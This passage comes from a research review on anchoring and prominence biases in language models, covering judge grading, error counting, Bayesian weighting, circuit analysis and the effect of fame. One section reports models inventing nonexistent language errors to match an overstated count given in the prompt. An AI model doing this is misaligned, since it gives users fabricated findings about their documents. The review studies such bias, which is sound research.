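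Correct behavior is clearer when models grade work, because the same text should get the same grade whatever an earlier judge thought of it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, eight models graded 20 texts on a scale from 0 to 5. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality. In the anchored condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave the attempt number and an earlier score. That score was random and always below 4, the threshold for acceptance, but the prompt presented it as genuine.

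Seven of the eight models gave lower grades on average in this condition than with no such information, by margins that their confidence intervals distinguish from zero:

| Model | Change in average grade | Change in share of texts accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
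| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (interval includes zero) | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Grades near the top of a scale have more room to fall than to rise, which could explain part of the drop. But the average grade also fell in 50 of the 60 combinations of model and text with an unanchored average between 3 and 4.5, and the mean change across all 60 was −0.23. The average change also varied by type of text. It was −0.05 for code reviews and between −0.28 and −0.34 for the other three types.

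Whether the number caused the shift is less certain, because the anchored prompt also added other details and no earlier score was high enough to pull a grade upward. A model that marks down any work an earlier judge rejected should lower its grade by about the same amount for every failing score, while a model that anchors on the score should lower its grade more when the score is lower. GPT-4.1 showed each pattern on a different text. On a piece of creative writing, its average grade was 5.00 with no extra information, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned only a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score. The grade was almost the same whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, its grade rose by about 0.27 points for each additional point in the earlier score.

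The researchers tried two remedies on that summary. When they warned the model to disregard the earlier score, its grade no longer depended on that score's value, but the average still fell 0.46 below the original grade, compared with 0.43 without the warning. When they told the model to analyse each criterion step by step, the drop grew to 0.63. These figures come from one model and one text.

The same study found a similar effect with labels. GPT-4.1 reviewed 441 marketing messages that an older model had classified for compliance with the rules and that people had labelled correctly. It corrected 21.6 percent of the older model's errors when the wrong label was hidden and 11.3 percent when it was shown. The researchers also attached false labels to messages that the older model had classified correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent, and it adopted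 the false label in 17 of the 167 cases that it got right without one. The warning worked better here, keeping accuracy at 74.4 percent with or without the false label. Labels are not quantities, so this result may reflect deference to an earlier judgment more than anchoring on a number.

Some prompts state a number as fact. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages, each with three to seven language errors. One prompt overstated the number of errors by two, and another understated it by two. Raising the stated count by four increased the number of errors that two GPT and two Claude models reported by 3.28 to 3.74. When the count was overstated, these four models reported exactly that number in at least 93 percent of cases. Two Gemini models moved by only 0.14 and 0.21, but they reported two or three errors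 too few under every prompt, so their stability does not show that they counted better.

A model may invent errors to reach the number stated in the prompt. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only "theirselves" when given no count. When told there were six, it added five false ones, including four nonexistent extra spaces. In a second test with 83 passages, stating the true count raised the models' average score for the number of errors by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score for correcting the right words by only 0.04.

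Yang notes that the models may have just followed the instruction. That is a more natural explanation than anchoring, since the prompt asserted the count and told the model to find that many errors. Either way, someone who uses a model to check documents gets an error count that reflects the prompt more than the document.

### Differences between models, anchors and tasks

Newer models are not consistently less affected. In SynAnchors, the larger models and the reasoning models did better, and Jhang found only small average effects of random numbers in two models of late 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. But Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found persistent anchoring in the stronger GPT models of their time. Grades dropped most with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1, while the grades from two of the three Llama models hardly changed. GPT-5.4 followed false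 error counts nearly as closely as the much older GPT-4o. *Value Leakage* (2026) included estimation questions framed as bets on a donation, each with a threshold. Claude Opus 4.8, at a high reasoning setting, usually gave much higher answers when the threshold was high than when it was low. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), anchoring was the only bias that consistently shifted all seven models' answers in the direction it shifts people's, and longer reasoning did not reduce it.

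Much of this disagreement disappears if the studies are grouped by whether the number looked relevant. Effects were small when Jhang's prompts labelled the numbers as random, and when the number came from a dice roll that obviously had no bearing on a theft. The earlier grades, thresholds and false error counts all looked relevant, and they shifted capable models' answers a long way in their direction. Stronger models may therefore have become better at ignoring plainly meaningless numbers, but not at doubting numbers that look like evidence. This interpretation is tentative because no single experiment in this group compared old and new models on both kinds of number.

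The effect also depends heavily on the task, mostly because of what the model already knows, as in Bose's contrast between familiar facts and invented quantities. People in comparable experiments fall between those two results, with an index of about 0.49. Telling the model which psychological effect the experiment was testing did not reduce the anchoring on invented quantities. In the pricing scenario of *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, where the model had no fact to recall, the largest index among five models was only 0.13. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge can therefore be strongly anchored, but isn't always. Bose did not test the cases in between, where a model knows something relevant but not the answer, and most forecasts and risk estimates that people request from models are of this kind.

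## Why some estimates resist an anchor and others do not

A formula from statistics shows how much a model's existing knowledge should matter, and so when a shift toward an anchor is a mistake.

### The anchor as evidence

Suppose a model has a prior estimate of a quantity, the one it would give without an anchor, and treats the anchor as a noisy measurement of the same quantity. If the errors of both are independent and normally distributed, the best combined estimate is a weighted mean:

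estimate = (1 − w) × prior estimate + w × anchor

w = prior variance / (prior variance + anchor variance)

A less certain prior has a larger variance, which increases the anchor's weight, w. The prior estimate is the same whether the anchor is high or low, so subtracting one answer from the other cancels it and leaves w times the difference between the anchors. The anchoring index therefore equals w, and an index of 0.4 is the correct response if the prior variance is two-thirds of the anchor variance.

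For quantities such as river lengths, errors are usually better expressed as ratios, so the calculation uses a logarithmic scale and w equals the logarithmic anchoring index. In the example below, the prior estimate is 150 kilometres and the anchors are 100 and 300 kilometres. The anchor's standard deviation is 1 on that scale, so it is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7.

| Prior standard deviation | Typical error of the prior | w | Estimate after 100 km | Estimate after 300 km |
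|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | factor of 1.2 | 0.04 | 148 km | 154 km |
| 1.0 | factor of 2.7 | 0.50 | 122 km | 212 km |

A truly random anchor should get no weight. A slot machine is equally likely to stop on 300 whether the river is short or long, so the number is not evidence for any length. In the formula, the anchor's variance is infinite, so w is 0 however uncertain the prior is. A model that has no information about the river should give a very uncertain estimate, but the uncertainty should be the same after either anchor.

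In practice, a model may doubt that a supposedly random number is random, because people usually mention numbers for a reason. If it gives a 10 percent probability to the number being a real hint, and a real hint would deserve a weight of 0.5, its index should be about 0.05. A small index after a supposedly random number can therefore be consistent with good reasoning, but a large one is hard to justify.

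A single index also cannot show whether a model weighs evidence. A model that always moved 40 percent of the way toward any number would have the same index as one that had correctly calculated a weight of 0.4. Telling them apart requires changing how reliable the information is and checking whether the weights change. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) did this in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, testing nine models on tasks such as estimating the position of a marker on a line. They fitted an equivalent formula to each model's answers, then blurred the images or supplied a longer history of earlier trials, both of which should make a model rely more on its prior.

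The more accurate models generally showed stronger signs of this kind of weighting, but accuracy did not guarantee it. GPT-5 Mini made almost no errors when given the information as text, yet it combined text and images inefficiently. The scoring was also lenient because it counted only the direction of each change in weight, not whether its size was right. The tasks had no anchors, so the results show that some models can adjust to the reliability of information, but not that they do so with a number in a question.

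### Known facts and invented quantities

For gpt-oss-120B, Bose found median indices of 0 on general-knowledge questions and 0.90 to 1.01 on invented quantities, which are close to the formula's two extremes. Both results cover six conditions, which combined three personas (agreeable, disagreeable or none) with prompts that did or did not name the effect under study.

Deference to the questioner does not seem to be the main reason estimates follow an anchor. Bose tested a disagreeable persona, a sentence describing the model as skeptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others. In a separate experiment, this persona stopped the model from conforming to a group's wrong answers. But when the quantities were invented and the prompt did not mention anchoring, it lowered the anchoring index only from 0.95 to 0.90.

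The result for invented quantities may not be a bias. Bose called the pattern mechanical in earlier drafts, but later considered it equally plausible that the model was making rational use of the only information it had. Someone asked whether an unfamiliar country produces more or less than 4,000 tonnes of an unfamiliar grain may reasonably guess a figure near 4,000. When the prior is that uncertain, even a weak hint should get a weight close to 1.

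This defence works only if the anchor is a hint. Bose did not vary where the number came from, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the model would have copied the result of a dice roll just as readily. Even a rational answer of this kind can mislead someone who mentions a figure, gets nearly the same figure back, and takes it as independent confirmation, although the model has added no information.

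Some models copy numbers they have no reason to trust. In Jhang's tests with anchors labelled as random, Qwen3-8B, a small open model that answered without writing out its reasoning, had an average logarithmic index of about 0.95. The high anchors were 2.25 times the low ones, so this index corresponds to answers about 2.15 times as large after a high anchor as after a low one. The formula gives a random number no weight, so this is a clear error. For gpt-oss-120B the index was 0.04, which corresponds to answers about 3 percent apart. Neither figure was supported by a successful hypothesis test, so both are only descriptive.

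A model that knows the answer can ignore random numbers and reliable sources alike, so a low index does not prove that a model judges sources well. Bose's experiment left out the informative cases, in which the model has partial knowledge. The experiment was also small, since the number of answers per condition implies only about eight questions of each kind, each repeated 20 times.

### Confidence, accuracy and the direction of the anchor

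Owusu and Feldman tested more of the middle range, using questions on which small models were certain to varying degrees. They took three versions each of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion:

- base models, trained only to predict text
- instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow requests
- distilled models, trained further on the output of the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1

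Each of the 50 questions had nine candidate answers, and the anchors were irrelevant slot-machine numbers that should have been given no weight. Owusu and Feldman defined certainty as the highest probability that a model gave to any candidate without the anchor. They measured accuracy by the distance between the model's mean answer and the true value, as a share of the true value. They measured the anchor's effect as the total variation distance between the model's answer distributions with and without it.

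Greater certainty predicted greater resistance to the anchor. Across all six models, the distance fell by 0.037 for each standard deviation increase in certainty, or by 0.052 in an analysis that allowed for differences between models and questions. Accuracy made no detectable difference once the analysis included certainty. The main results held when Owusu and Feldman expanded the set to 99 questions.

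A model that weighs evidence should resist an anchor when it is confident, even if it is wrong, because the formula for w contains the variance of the prior and not its error. For example, Mahatma Gandhi died at 78. A model that is nearly sure he died at 70 has a narrow prior and should hardly change its estimate. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ages from 74 to 79 has a mean answer closer to the truth, but it has more reason to use outside information.

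The same pattern can arise without any weighing of evidence. Suppose an anchor always adds 1 to the score of the candidate that matches it, before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. One model gives 0.92 to a favourite answer and 0.01 to each of the other eight, including the anchor. The extra point raises the anchor's probability from 0.01 to about 0.03. A second model is unsure and gives each of the nine candidates about 0.11, so the extra point raises the anchor's probability to 0.25. The total variation distance between the distributions with and without the anchor is more than eight times as large in the second model, although the anchor changed the scores by the same amount in both.

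Owusu and Feldman's result may therefore partly reflect the arithmetic of probabilities, so it does not show that models treat the slot-machine number as evidence. Comparing changes in the scores at different levels of certainty would help separate the two explanations. Under either one, someone with access to the token probabilities could use certainty to identify which estimates are likely to move, even without knowing the correct answers.

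Post-training, which turns a base model into an instruction-tuned or distilled one, appeared to strengthen the link. When certainty was one standard deviation higher, the distance was 0.084 lower in the instruction-tuned models and 0.066 lower in the distilled ones, but only 0.012 lower in the base models, which was not significant. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the link may also exist within each base model but disappear when the two base models are combined, because they express confidence on different scales. If so, post-training may have made confidence more comparable between models rather than making confident models more resistant.

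Their support for this suggestion is weak. They ran a separate regression for each model and found the link in all six, though only marginally in the Qwen base model. But those regressions also estimate a separate level for each question, and a model's certainty on a question is the same under both anchors. The regressions therefore cannot separate the effect of certainty from other differences between questions. The combined analysis does not have this problem, so the general link between certainty and resistance is better supported than the effect of post-training. The distilled Qwen model also came from a version specialised in mathematics, so training method was not the only difference between the Qwen models.

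High anchors had more effect than low ones in all six models, and the difference was statistically significant in four. It was largest at medium certainty. In the instruction-tuned models, 78 to 86 percent of the shifts after high anchors were toward the anchor, compared with 50 to 64 percent after low anchors. Owusu and Feldman suggest that models are generally more sensitive to numbers that extend the range of answers upward.

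The distance between anchor and answer could also contribute to the asymmetry. The anchors came from experiments on people, so the high and low anchors may not have been equally far from a model's unanchored answer. Gandhi died at 78, so the high anchor of 79 is one year off and the low anchor of 64 is 14 years off. The asymmetry is also not universal. In the multiple-choice tests by Owusu and colleagues, the instruction-tuned Llama model's mean answer moved down by 6.3 percent of the candidate range after low anchors but up by only 2.3 percent after high ones. The other three models moved further after high anchors.

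### How the anchor reaches the answer

Owusu and colleagues also looked for the connections that carry an anchor's influence inside those four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They converted 100 questions to multiple choice, with nine lettered options, one of which was the anchor. They then measured m, the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the anchor option. A lower m means the anchor competes more strongly with the correct answer. On average, anchors lowered m by amounts ranging from 0.12 for low anchors in the Llama base model to 7.10 for high anchors in the instruction-tuned Qwen model.

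The study treats each model as a network whose components are attention heads, the separate units of an attention module, and feed-forward modules. Pathways carry signals from one component to another. The most reliable method for finding the important pathways had four steps:

1. Run each question with the anchor, and again with a string of X's in its place.
2. For every pathway, multiply the difference in its signal between the two runs by an estimate of how strongly m responds to that signal. This approximates the effect of swapping the signals without having to test each pathway separately.
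3. Rank the pathways by the size of this product and keep the highest, such as the top 5 percent. This set is called a circuit.
4. Run the question with the X's, but replace every signal outside the circuit with the one from the anchored run.

The last step tests whether the circuit can keep m at its unanchored value when the rest of the model behaves as if the anchor were present:

recovery = (m with circuit kept − m with everything replaced) / (m without anchor − m with everything replaced)

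A recovery of 1 means the circuit accounts for the whole gap. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, recovery was 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 for random sets of pathways. A similar method that selected whole components recovered only 0.60 to 0.71. The anchor's influence thus seems to depend more on particular connections than on a few biased components, though pathways also have an advantage because they are smaller and can be selected more precisely.

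High and low anchors acted through much of the same circuitry. At the 5 percent size, the circuits for the two directions shared about two-thirds of their pathways. Using the circuit for one direction to recover the effect of the other gave an average recovery of 0.93 to 0.98. The stronger pull of high anchors is therefore unlikely to come from an entirely separate mechanism.

Circuits transferred less reliably between base and instruction-tuned models. Average recovery stayed above 0.90, but some small circuits failed. For low anchors in the Qwen base model, the model's own top 5 percent of pathways recovered 0.92 of the effect, while the top 5 percent from its instruction-tuned version recovered only 0.29. Other transfers worked well, and a few overshot, with recoveries above 1. A remedy that targeted particular pathways in a base model would therefore need retesting after instruction tuning.

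The important pathways were mostly in the earlier layers of the Llama models but in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models. The Llama result broadly agrees with the layer tracing in the SynAnchors study. A finding about where anchoring occurs in one model family may not apply to another.

These experiments help explain how an anchor influences the answer, but not why some estimates resist it. The analysis averaged over questions and did not compare questions a model was confident about with questions it was unsure about. The anchor was also one of the answer options, so some pathways may only match a number in the prompt to the same number in the list. Owusu and colleagues did not test whether disabling the pathways would reduce anchoring or impair the model's ability to use relevant numbers.

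*Anchors in the Machine* examines the parts of the prompt rather than the parts of the model. Valencia-Clavijo asked six models, from GPT-Neo-125M to Llama-2-7B, what percentage of United Nations members belong to groups such as Asian or French-speaking countries. The study calculated the probability that each model would answer with each whole percentage from 0 to 100. Each model received five questions with two pairs of anchors per question, and the mean answer was higher after the high anchor in 58 of the 60 comparisons.

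Valencia-Clavijo then divided each prompt into four parts: an opening scene, the comparison question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor itself. For each of the eight combinations of the first three parts, the study measured how much adding the anchor changed the logarithm of an answer's probability. The average of these eight changes is called a Banzhaf value, after a measure of voting power. The study then averaged the values over all 101 answers and compared the results for high and low anchors.

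The anchor's contribution was larger for the high anchor in only 40 of the 60 comparisons. In GPT-Neo-125M, every high anchor raised the mean answer, but the anchor's contribution was smaller for the high anchor in eight of ten comparisons.

This mismatch probably reflects the measure more than anchoring. The mean answer depends on the probabilities of the 101 answers relative to one another. If an anchor doubled all of them, the average contribution would rise, but the mean answer would stay the same because the study rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If an anchor instead raised the log probabilities of high answers and lowered those of low answers by the same amount, the mean answer would rise while the average contribution stayed at zero. Separate contributions for answers near the anchor and far from it would be more informative.

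Fixed lists of answers can affect the results in other ways. A model with no information about the answer that spreads its probability evenly from 0 to 100 percent has a mean of 50, which looks like a moderate estimate. GPT-Neo-125M's mean answers were between about 40 and 61 percent on all ten question-and-anchor combinations. In Owusu and colleagues' tests of the instruction-tuned Qwen model, both anchors moved the mean answer in the expected direction on 66 percent of questions when the list had nine options, but on only 2 percent when it had two.

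The models in these three studies of probabilities and circuits all have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none was allowed to reason before answering. Bose's model is much larger and could answer freely, but that experiment recorded only its answers. The leading models of late 2026 reason at length, and outside researchers can't inspect their internal signals. It is therefore unknown whether certainty helps those models resist anchors in the same way, though researchers could estimate their certainty from the spread of repeated answers.

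## How an entity's prominence affects comparisons and estimates

Like people, a model can use something's prominence, or how well known it is, as a clue to an answer, even when the prompt contains no anchor. For example, the training data may mention a river many times even if the model cannot give its length, and famous rivers tend to be longer than obscure ones.

### Fame as a clue in human judgment

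In *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), Goldstein and Gigerenzer defined the recognition heuristic, by which someone who recognises only one of two things infers that it has the higher value. They asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two-thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. Every German had heard of San Diego, but about half did not recognise San Antonio. The Americans could not use the heuristic because they knew both names.

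The rule is only as good as the link between recognition and size. Goldstein and Gigerenzer measure that link with the recognition validity:

recognition validity = R / (R + W)

Among pairs in which a person recognises only one item, R is the number in which that item is larger and W the number in which it is smaller. Recognition is usually linked to size through a source such as newspapers. Rich universities get more coverage and readers come to know their names, so recognising a university is weak evidence that it has a large endowment. The rule of picking the recognised item as the larger one fails when things are famous for other reasons, as when a small town is known for a battle.

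The recognition heuristic treats recognition as all or nothing. Nearly every name in a typical test probably appeared in a large model's training data, so degrees of familiarity matter more and the human research on availability is more relevant. Brown and Siegler (1991), in *Understanding and Improving Real-world Quantitative Estimation*, asked 24 students to rate their knowledge of 99 countries and estimate the populations. Rated knowledge accounted for 35 percent of the unique variance in the estimates, while true population and land area each accounted for no more than 4 percent. The students gave higher estimates for better-known countries than for lesser-known countries of the same size.

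The students then learned the true populations of 24 of the countries and estimated all 99 again. For the other 75, the typical error fell by 48 percent, from 20.9 million to 10.9 million. But the students ranked the countries hardly any better than before, and they relied on familiarity at least as much. They had learned how large countries generally are, but not which ones are larger. In a second experiment, the ranking improved when all the populations provided contradicted the students' belief that European countries are large and Asian ones small.

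### Comparing two named things

Fame is a more useful cue for some subjects than for others. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) took up to 1,000 of the most viewed items of ten kinds from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They paired each item with two random opponents, one from the smaller half of its group and one from the larger half.

| Comparison | Pairs in which the better-known item is larger |
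|---|---|
| Countries by population | 68% |
| Stadiums by capacity | 65% |
| Cities by population | 63% |
| Peppers by heat | 61% |
| Rivers by length | 61% |
| Universities by enrolment | 61% |
| People by social media followers | 58% |
| Mountains by elevation | 56% |
| Buildings by height | 50% |
| Chemical elements by atomic number | 24% |

Fame doesn't help in comparing buildings, and it is misleading for chemical elements because the best-known ones, such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen, are light. It might be more useful for pairs that include very obscure items, which this selection mostly left out.

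Lehmann and colleagues tested ten open models on these comparisons. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters and came from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families. Each pair appeared in 12 prompts, made up of six wordings with the names in both orders. Half the wordings asked for the larger item and half for the smaller. In separate prompts, the models estimated each item's value on its own.

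The models' comparisons often contradicted their own numerical estimates. The models would have answered substantially more comparisons correctly by choosing the entity with the larger estimate. The smallest models did barely better than chance. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate estimates than some much bigger models but did worse on the comparisons, so a wrong comparison does not prove that a model lacks the facts.

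Two details of the method may exaggerate this gap. When an answer contained several numbers, the software kept the one closest to the truth. For cities, the number prompts asked for the population including the metropolitan area, while the comparison prompts did not. Neither is likely to explain a gap that appears across so many subjects.

To find out what the models used instead of their numbers, the researchers had to separate clues that normally occur together. Mount Everest is famous, often appears near the word "tallest", and is in fact the tallest mountain. They therefore classified each question by whether each of four cues favoured the correct answer:

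- prominence, measured by page views
- the order of the names in the prompt
- word association, or how close a name is to words such as "longest" rather than "shortest" in a standard map of word meanings
- the model's own numbers

They then drew equal numbers of questions from all 16 combinations, so that each cue was right half the time and varied independently of the others. This discarded most of the data, leaving, for example, only 96 of 4,704 country questions for OLMo2-32B.

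The effect of each cue is a risk ratio:

risk ratio = accuracy when the cue favours the correct answer / accuracy when it favours the wrong answer

Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time when the longer river is also the more famous one, and 50 percent of the time when it is the less famous one. The risk ratio is 0.60/0.50 = 1.2. If the two cases are equally common, the model picks the more famous river as the longer one 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a model that ignores fame. The ratio depends on the starting accuracy. A rise from 80 to 90 percent is also ten points but gives a ratio of 1.125, so ratios for different models are not directly comparable.

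The ratios for prominence were about 1.1 to 1.25 in models of all sizes, and those for word association were slightly lower, typically 1.05 to 1.15. The order of the names had a larger effect than either, with a ratio of almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B. The ratio for the models' own numbers grew with model size and reached about 1.5 in the largest models. In most of the smaller and mid-sized models, the order of the names had more influence than the models' own numbers.

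The models seem to associate fame with size. A habit of naming famous things probably doesn't fully explain the prominence effect, because it would help when the prompt asked for the larger item and hurt when it asked for the smaller, and the two would largely cancel out. Still, the effect is small enough that an unmeasured factor could account for it, as Lehmann and colleagues acknowledge.

Relying on fame can also be reasonable when a model's own estimate is very uncertain, because other evidence then deserves more weight, as with anchors. The larger models behaved roughly this way. They were more likely to follow their own numerical estimates when those estimates were accurate, when they stayed stable across different wordings, and when the two being compared were far apart. The smallest models hardly made such distinctions, which helps explain why larger models made better comparisons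 even when their estimates were no more accurate.

When the three Qwen3 models could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before answering, their accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and the agreement between their choices and their own numerical estimates rose by nearly as much. The effects of prominence, order and word association became negligible in the two larger models, but prominence affected the smallest model about as much as before.

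The agreement was still far from complete, partly because the numbers in the reasoning could differ from the model's separate estimates. When estimating the lengths separately, Qwen3-32B gave 120 kilometres for the Breg river and 76 for the Krka, although their true lengths are 49 and 73. When asked which was shorter, it described the Krka as famous for its waterfalls, estimated about 30 kilometres for the Breg and 70 for the Krka, and correctly chose the Breg. In many other cases, the model seemed to have chosen an answer before it produced any numbers, so better accuracy after reasoning does not prove that it reached the answer by comparing the two values.

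### Choosing among famous and obscure answers

A multiple-choice question can include wrong answers that are much better known than the correct one. In one question whose answer was Marie de' Medici, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose the more famous Marguerite of Valois. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used 12,210 questions to test how common such errors are. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each question, and the researchers selected three, either at random or by Wikipedia page views. The question and the correct answer stayed the same.

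Page views are only a stand-in for how often a name occurs in training text, but they seem to be a fairly good one. Their rank correlation with the probability that a model gave to each name averaged 0.70 across 22 open models. These are the same models' average results on the questions:

| Wrong answers | Accuracy | Choice of one of the two best-known options |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5% | 46.4% |
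| All better known than the correct answer | 43.8% | 53.6% |
| All less known than the correct answer | 43.3% | 55.9% |

Abdallah and colleagues call the second condition a popular trap. The 66 percent figure in their summary for popular but wrong choices in this condition comes from DeepSeek-V2-Lite on one of the four question sets, and the average over all models and sets is 53.6 percent. The third condition is weaker than it looks, because the researchers used random wrong answers when they had too few obscure ones.

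In the trap, the correct answer is always the least known of the four, so choosing either of the two best-known options is an error. If the models had spread their errors evenly over the three wrong answers, they would have chosen those two in about 37 percent of cases. They actually chose them in 53.6 percent, which is good evidence that fame affected which wrong answer they chose.

Whether fame drew the models away from correct answers is much less clear, since average accuracy was almost the same in all three conditions. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous names may fit the question poorly and be easier to rule out, which could have hidden some of the harm. More capable models, however, lost accuracy on the one question set they took. Compared with random wrong answers, the trap reduced accuracy from 65.1 to 58.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 62.8 to 55.4 percent for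 Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 70.1 to 64.5 percent for the reasoning model o1-mini. All three are well behind the best models of late 2026.

Some of the paper's most striking figures follow from its design. It reports a correlation of −0.89 between being correct and choosing a popular option in the trap, where the correct option is by definition the least popular. The same applies to its finding that 99.8 percent of errors on certain questions went to an answer better known than the correct one.

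Those questions came from a test of whether models erred because they did not know the answer. Five models first answered without seeing any options. On the questions they got right, they chose the correct option in the trap only 52 percent of the time. Without knowing their accuracy on the same questions with random wrong answers, we cannot tell how much of this loss is due to fame. The errors suggest a small effect. The models chose one of the two best-known options in 35.8 percent of cases, compared with the 32 percent expected if they had spread their errors evenly, and most of the excess came from Gemma-2-9B.

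The models' confidence was a poor indicator of these errors. On one question set, when the models chose a very well-known option, they gave it an average probability of 0.52, but only 3.5 percent of those choices were correct. When they chose a little-known option, the average probability was 0.53, and 46 percent were correct. The low accuracy for famous options is largely due to how the researchers built the questions, but a model that could detect when it was guessing should have been less confident.

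In another condition, the correct option was "None of the above". Models chose it only 11 percent of the time, and chose the most famous name 34 percent of the time. If the remaining answers had been split evenly among the three names, each would have received about 30 percent, so the main problem here was that models picked a name when none was correct, and fame added only a little.

To reduce the effect, Abdallah and colleagues lower each option's probability according to its fame:

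new weight = original probability × (1 − b × fame / fame of the best-known option)

They estimate b, the strength of the correction, partly from a small set of questions with known answers. In their worked example, b is 0.732. The best-known option has a fame of 0.92, and the correction reduces its original probability of 0.40 to a weight of 0.107. The correct answer has a fame of 0.35, so it drops less, from 0.20 to 0.144, and becomes the model's choice. A further step makes the probabilities less extreme without changing their order.

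The correction, which penalizes better-known options, raised average accuracy from 43.8 to 75.8 percent when the correct answer was always the least known option. Any penalty on fame should help in that case. When the wrong answers were chosen at random, accuracy rose from 42.5 to 49.6 percent. This smaller gain is a better guide to the correction's practical value, but it may also be inflated because the correct answers in these question sets are mostly obscure. The correction also requires token probabilities and a measure of fame for every option.

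Changing the prompt had a much smaller effect. In four models, warning about popular options or asking the model to consider each option step by step changed accuracy in the trap by between −4.3 and +3.8 percentage points. The researchers normally took the answer from the probabilities of the four letters immediately after the prompt. If they did so here, the models could not work through the steps, which could explain why the step-by-step prompt did not bring the benefits that reasoning brought in Lehmann and colleagues' comparisons.

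### What models know about famous and obscure things

Prominence may also affect estimates indirectly, because a model usually has more facts about famous things. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list all the facts they had about a person, place or other subject as short statements. Precision is the share of these statements that passages from Wikipedia and the web supported. Recall is the share of the facts in those sources that the statements covered.

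They tested three models on 200 subjects at each of three levels of prominence, this time measured by the number of Wikidata statements about each subject. The top level contains roughly the most prominent 5 percent.

| Model | Measure | Low prominence | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 34.0% | 34.0% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 69.0% | 64.2% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 35.4% | 36.8% | 47.2% |
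| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 37.4% | 42.8% | 48.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 9.2% | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 46.4% | 43.0% | 43.4% |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 covered more of the known facts about the most prominent subjects, but only DeepSeek's statements about them were also more reliable. Llama 4 Scout's results hardly changed with prominence. Each percentage comes from a sample of 500 statements or facts, so differences of three or four points could easily be due to chance.

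The prompt may have caused some of the increase in recall. It included a hint that very popular subjects might have 50 to 100 facts or more and less popular ones only 5 or 10. A model that followed this hint would write more about famous subjects even if it had learned the same number of facts about every subject. Low precision does not always mean that a model's statements are false, because a true statement counts as unsupported if the retrieved passages do not mention it.

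These results give no simple rule for how much to trust an estimate about a famous subject. If a model has less information about an obscure subject, its estimates should be less certain and move more toward an anchor. None of the three studies of prominence in models tested that prediction.

### Prominence and open estimates

An effect of fame on comparisons does not show that models overestimate famous things. A model could estimate two lengths without any influence from fame and then ignore both numbers when it compares the rivers. Fame could also inflate one estimate without changing which of the two is larger. Testing for inflation requires a signed error, which distinguishes estimates that are too high from those that are too low:

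signed error = ln(estimate / true value)

In an appendix, Lehmann and colleagues measure the accuracy of the models' numbers with an unsigned error, which is the absolute difference between the estimate and the true value, divided by their average. Estimates of twice and half the true value both have an unsigned error of 0.67, whereas their signed errors are +0.69 and −0.69. Lehmann and colleagues report the unsigned error by model and subject, not by prominence. The answer options in Abdallah and colleagues' questions are names or facts, and Giordano and Razniewski checked statements rather than measuring the size of errors.

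So none of these studies directly shows that models overestimate the size of prominent things. Brown and Siegler's finding is direct evidence of this effect only in people. Whether models overestimate the probability of vivid risks is a separate question, because a risk can be famous without being common.

Lehmann and colleagues collected the kinds of data needed for a first test, namely the models' numbers, the true values and the page views. A researcher could fit this equation to them:

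signed error = a + b × ln(page views) + c × ln(true value)

A positive b would mean that, among things of the same true size, models give higher estimates for better-known ones. The true value has to be included because uncertain estimates tend to move toward a typical value, so they are often too high for small things and too low for large ones. Qwen3-32B's estimate for the Breg was more than twice the true length, while its estimate for the better-known Krka was almost right. A single pair is not evidence of a pattern, but it shows that models can overestimate obscure things too.

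Even a positive b would not prove that a model gives fame too much weight. Suppose famous rivers average 600 kilometres and obscure ones 150, and a model with only a vague memory of each river's length gives equal weight to that memory and to the group's average. For two rivers of 300 kilometres, one famous and one obscure, it would typically estimate 450 and 225. Yet if its memories are right on average within each group, its estimates are too. To show that the model overweights fame, a researcher would have to find that its estimates for famous things are too high on average.

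### Masking and swapping names

A more direct test changes the name and leaves the evidence the same. For example, a prompt could give a river's drainage area, average flow and climate, and ask for its length in four versions:

1. with the river's real name
2. with a neutral label such as "River A"
3. with the name of a much more famous river
4. with the name of another river about as well known as the real one

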